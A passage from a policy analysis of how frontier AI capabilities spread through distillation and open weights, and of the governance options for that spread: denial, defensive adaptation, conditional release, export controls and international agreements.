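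Providers can forbid applications from selling conversations and cut off those they catch. The Senate bill would also let the government sanction foreign resellers that knowingly give barred companies access. But the bill less clearly covers a company that only buys the conversations, since it may never have used an account or accepted any terms.

People also publish model outputs in software projects, forum answers and free datasets. If a developer trains a model on recent web pages, as DeepSeek did, the model will learn something from closed models even if the developer doesn't intend it to. A provider could prevent this only by forbidding its customers to publish outputs they paid for.

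## What can governance do if capabilities spread anyway?

Providers can slow distillation but can't cut off every source of their models' answers, and their defences against distillation don't affect published or stolen weights. Governments therefore have to decide how hard to try to keep dangerous capabilities scarce and how much to spend preparing for them to spread. They could also set conditions for open-weight releases or seek agreements with other countries. Few people support only one of these approaches, but people disagree about which should come first.

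### Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

The best-known case for denial is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments do with nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and require strong safeguards. The strategy relies on deterrence between rival powers, because a country that seemed about to dominate AI could expect the others to sabotage its projects.

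Scarcity is valuable because a single misuse may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose everyone who has some capability independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. With n holders, the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

That is about 1% for ten holders and 63% for a thousand. Denying access can therefore be worthwhile even if it only delays the increase from ten holders to a thousand.

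The main reply, from Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling, so a government trying to keep that capability scarce would have to control more and more people and ordinary computers. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only determines who can get it easily. Its test case is Claude Mythos. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not stop GLM-5.3 from coming close to it in hacking.

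Denial also requires better security than the leading developers seem to have. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Greek news article *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (Newsit, 2026). At that level they could withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says that Chinese developers build their models by smuggling chips, using overseas data centres and distilling American models. Governments could tighten controls on these three routes, but existing controls have already failed to block them.

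Some restrictions on access may even encourage open release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes how China, which cannot match American spending on hardware, publishes its models and lets developers around the world improve them. This partly offsets the chip controls. Restrictions on American models can also drive customers away. After the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

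### Using the lag to prepare

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, sorts such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For ransomware attacks on hospitals, police could arrest the gangs, hospitals could install software updates, and good backups would let a hospital recover without paying.

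Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then gives users 30 days to install the fix before it publishes the details. Those 120 days are about as long as a four-month lag, so defenders working at this pace would have to find every flaw on the first day.

In practice, users install updates at very different speeds. If defenders take F days to find a flaw and X days to fix it, and half the remaining machines get the update every h days, the share still exposed when the lag of L days ends is

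U = 2^(−(L − F − X) / h)

If the fix isn't ready by then, every machine is exposed. The table assumes that defenders find each flaw after 30 days. It also assumes that a fix takes 15 days for a browser, 45 for company server software and 90 for hospital equipment, with half-lives of 5, 30 and 180 days respectively.

| Share still exposed after a lag of | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
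|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves | 13% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Company servers | 100% | 35% | 9% | 2% |
| Hospital equipment | 100% | 100% | 79% | 63% |

A four-month lag gives ample time to update the browser but is too short to help the hospital. Two more months would reduce the exposed share of company servers from 35% to 9%. Installing updates three times as fast would reduce it to 4% without any extra lag, so funding faster updates could achieve more than modestly delaying the spread of the capability.

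The table follows one flaw at a time, but Mythos found hundreds in Firefox alone, according to the R Street Institute. If a model finds 500 flaws and the software's maintainers can fix 50 a month, 300 will still be open after four months. AI can help write the fixes, but somebody still has to check that they don't break anything.

Once a capable model is public, attackers can use it to work out from each fix where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. The number of unpatched copies of Firefox halves every five days, so 87% are still exposed one day after a fix comes out. Defenders therefore need to use the lag before such a model becomes public to speed up their updates permanently, as well as to clear the backlog of old flaws.

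Defenders get more time if they can use a model before the public can. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer this early access through their restricted-access programmes, but it mostly helps organisations with the staff to use it. A large software company can fix its own product, while a hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to issue a fix and then find a time when it can switch the equipment off.

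### Defences that take years

Some defences take far longer to put in place than any estimate of the lag. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then jointly said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Raschka was probably referring to the official announcement when he wrote on 3 December that "today's cryptography announcements" had made him curious about the lag.

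The companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's 30 November papers on lattice cryptography, a different kind of mathematics. Those papers pose no immediate threat to existing cryptography either, as Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The remedy for the newly disclosed weaknesses is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are also intended to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for different parts of their most important systems. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. Even the end of 2030 is 49 months after the announcement, about twelve times the four-month lag. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish moving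 their systems in the first half of 2027, so even rich and technically skilled companies may need about seven months.

There is no public evidence that an open-weight model can find the same weaknesses, and the models that found them have not been released. Still, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could take the companies' findings, and a mathematical discovery may be short enough to pass on in a conversation. The companies have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. But no update can protect data that an adversary has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

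Defending people against a new disease also takes a long time. Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even that would take up most of a four-month lag, and manufacturers would still have to make and deliver billions of doses. Developers also can't start on a vaccine against a specific engineered virus until they know what it is. So defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of waste water, have to be in place beforehand.

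Governments can also control the physical steps that turn knowledge into a weapon. Many ways of making a dangerous virus or toxin involve ordering custom DNA from a company. The company can check the order against known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from a closed, downloaded or stolen model.

AI can weaken this control too. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins redesigned with publicly available AI tools. Updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Companies still have to install such updates, and a customer can look for a seller that doesn't screen, so screening depends on rules that apply to every seller.

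### Releasing weights on conditions

Supporters of managed openness want developers to keep publishing capable models, but only after testing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Because a release cannot be undone, the tests would have to come first and include attempts to make the model more dangerous through further training, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

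The case for American open-weight releases is partly about competition. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that the United States could lose the global user base and its influence over technical standards even if its models are slightly better. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

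The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading developers an antitrust exemption if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The developers want the exemption so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation. Each model would have to pass independent risk tests before release. The schedule would let American customers plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

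Each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute thinks that some models would meet all three conditions, but admits that the range may be narrow. It could be very narrow for hacking, because an American model that was better than Kimi K3 at programming would probably also be better at writing exploits, and there is no agreed score at which a release becomes too dangerous.

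The trade has two other weaknesses. Published models would be easier to distill. A developer that refused to publish its models would also lose its protection when sharing warnings about fraudulent accounts, so other developers would be less well informed. A government that thinks such warnings are useful has good reason to protect them without asking for anything in return.

Hedlin would instead have the government pay developers. It would set performance and safety criteria and promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that delivered open-weight models meeting them. This would not change antitrust law, but officials would have to choose safety criteria that still made sense a year after the weights were released.

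### Countries that depend on other countries' weights

Many governments build their national models on foreign open weights. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Among the model projects that disclose their base model, most fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those base models are American. Alibaba's Qwen is in use in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

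About 40% of the model projects start from scratch, partly because governments worry that foreign suppliers could cut them off. The resulting models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

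China may restrict exports of its model weights under draft controls, published on 16 October 2026, that cover 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the controls would not cover access through an API.

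Unlike American rules, these controls could stop the most capable Chinese weights before anyone publishes them. Their effect depends on how officials grant licences, because the draft also promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so yet. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the draft has not stopped major releases.

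The thresholds also have gaps. ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that developers could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters. None of Z.ai's models had reached that size, so only the top-ten test could have covered GLM-5.3, despite its hacking ability. A small student model distilled from a covered one might meet none of the three tests.

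CNAS (2026) introduces *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by describing the draft as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models. Reuters had reported in July that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models, and that the options included a ban on public release. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security. In his July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

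An article in Lawfare compares reliance on Chinese models to Ethiopia's experience with a Chinese-built telephone network. Ethiopia regained some bargaining power only after years, by bringing in a second Chinese supplier. Open weights create a weaker form of dependence, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer or Beijing decides. If they cut it off, it would get no new versions, and its model would gradually fall behind.

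### What an international agreement could verify

After Xi met President Trump in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other about a stolen model or an attack in progress, but neither measure limits what companies in either country distil or publish. Stronger commitments would require each government to check whether the other was keeping them.

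| Possible commitment | What inspectors could check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised distillation | Training data, compared with the teacher's records | Buy the answers from a reseller, or rewrite them |
| No release of weights above a set level of ability | Download sites, and test results from before the release | Let somebody leak the file anonymously |
| No training run above a set size | Chips and electricity use in data centres | Use better methods to get the same ability from a smaller run |

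Inspectors are most likely to notice a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers takes far less computing, so inspectors would have to read the training data to detect it. The other model's provider would also have to show them its customers' conversations. A watermark could help when the fine-tuned model's weights are public, but that model's developer may have removed it.

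Governments could more easily check compliance with an agreement about fraud. An American provider could report a network of fake accounts, the Chinese authorities could investigate the reseller behind it, and the provider could see whether the traffic stopped. But American agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, so they may doubt that it would investigate in good faith.

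Anyone can see when a model's weights are posted online, but by then it is too late to undo the release. A useful agreement would therefore need to require independent tests before publication. China's draft licences could give Beijing a way to require such tests. The draft uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, but at present that threshold would restrict almost nothing that China publishes, because the largest Chinese training runs use only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk. For a shared standard, China and the United States would have to agree on tests of what a model can do.

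Hedlin argues that such an agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open-weight models, because they would then be making comparable commitments. If the United States proposed limits that applied only to Chinese models, China could see them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Hedlin also wants the United States to share methods for making open-weight models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But each model the United States releases to strengthen its negotiating position would be another that nobody can withdraw.

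### If the leading developers slow down

Some people want developers to slow down frontier AI so that safety work can keep pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for coordination on the pace of progress. An obvious objection is that followers would keep going and overtake the leader, but whether they could depends on how much of their progress comes from the leader's models.

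A simple model shows the difference. Let g be the leader's advantage in index points. Each month the leader gains a points, while the follower gains r points through its own work and closes a fraction c of the gap by copying. The gap one month later is

g + a − r − c·g

Suppose two followers are each 6 points behind the leader, and all three gain 1 point a month. The dependent follower gains 0.1 points from its own work and 0.9 from copying (r = 0.1, c = 0.15). The independent follower copies nothing (r = 1, c = 0). The table shows what happens over a year when the leader slows down.

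| After 12 months | Leader halves its pace | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent follower's position | 3.1 points behind | 0.3 points behind |
| Dependent follower's monthly gain | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Independent follower's position | Level | 6 points ahead |
| Independent follower's monthly gain | 1 point | 1 point |

If the leader stops, it loses most of its advantage over both followers. The dependent follower can go on copying the leader's existing model, but then it nearly stops too, so the best model in the world hardly improves. The independent follower passes the leader after six months and keeps improving. A slowdown among American companies could therefore slow the whole field if their followers are mostly dependent. If they are mostly independent, slowing the field would also require Chinese participation.

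Even a complete stop would only delay capabilities that nobody has developed yet. Existing ones would keep spreading as they became cheaper to reproduce.

Real followers fall somewhere between the two in the table, and the gap alone would not show soon enough which one a follower more closely resembles. Three months after the leader halved its pace, the dependent follower would be 4.7 points behind and the independent one 4.5. Epoch AI's confidence range for a single model's score can be 11 points wide, so nobody could detect that 0.2-point difference. By the time the difference was large enough to detect, the leader might have lost its advantage.

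Better evidence could come from followers that lose access to their teacher models. If they depend on distillation, the stronger defences of autumn 2026 should slow them, especially in reasoning, coding and tool use, which the distillation campaigns mainly targeted. The early signs are mixed, and later delays could instead come from a chip shortage caused by the overseas data-centre rule.

Comparing ByteDance with companies that distil could help separate the two causes, if ByteDance's reported ban on distilling rivals' models is still in force. A chip shortage should slow both if they rely on overseas computing to a similar extent, whereas better defences against distillation should slow only the companies that distil.

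We would also learn something if a follower matched a new capability before it could have copied any model that had it. GLM-5.3 may be such a case, although Z.ai got some help from other American models. The most direct test would be to train the same large base model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Only the follower has both the base model and the data, so outsiders would need its cooperation to run this test, perhaps as part of an agreement to slow down.
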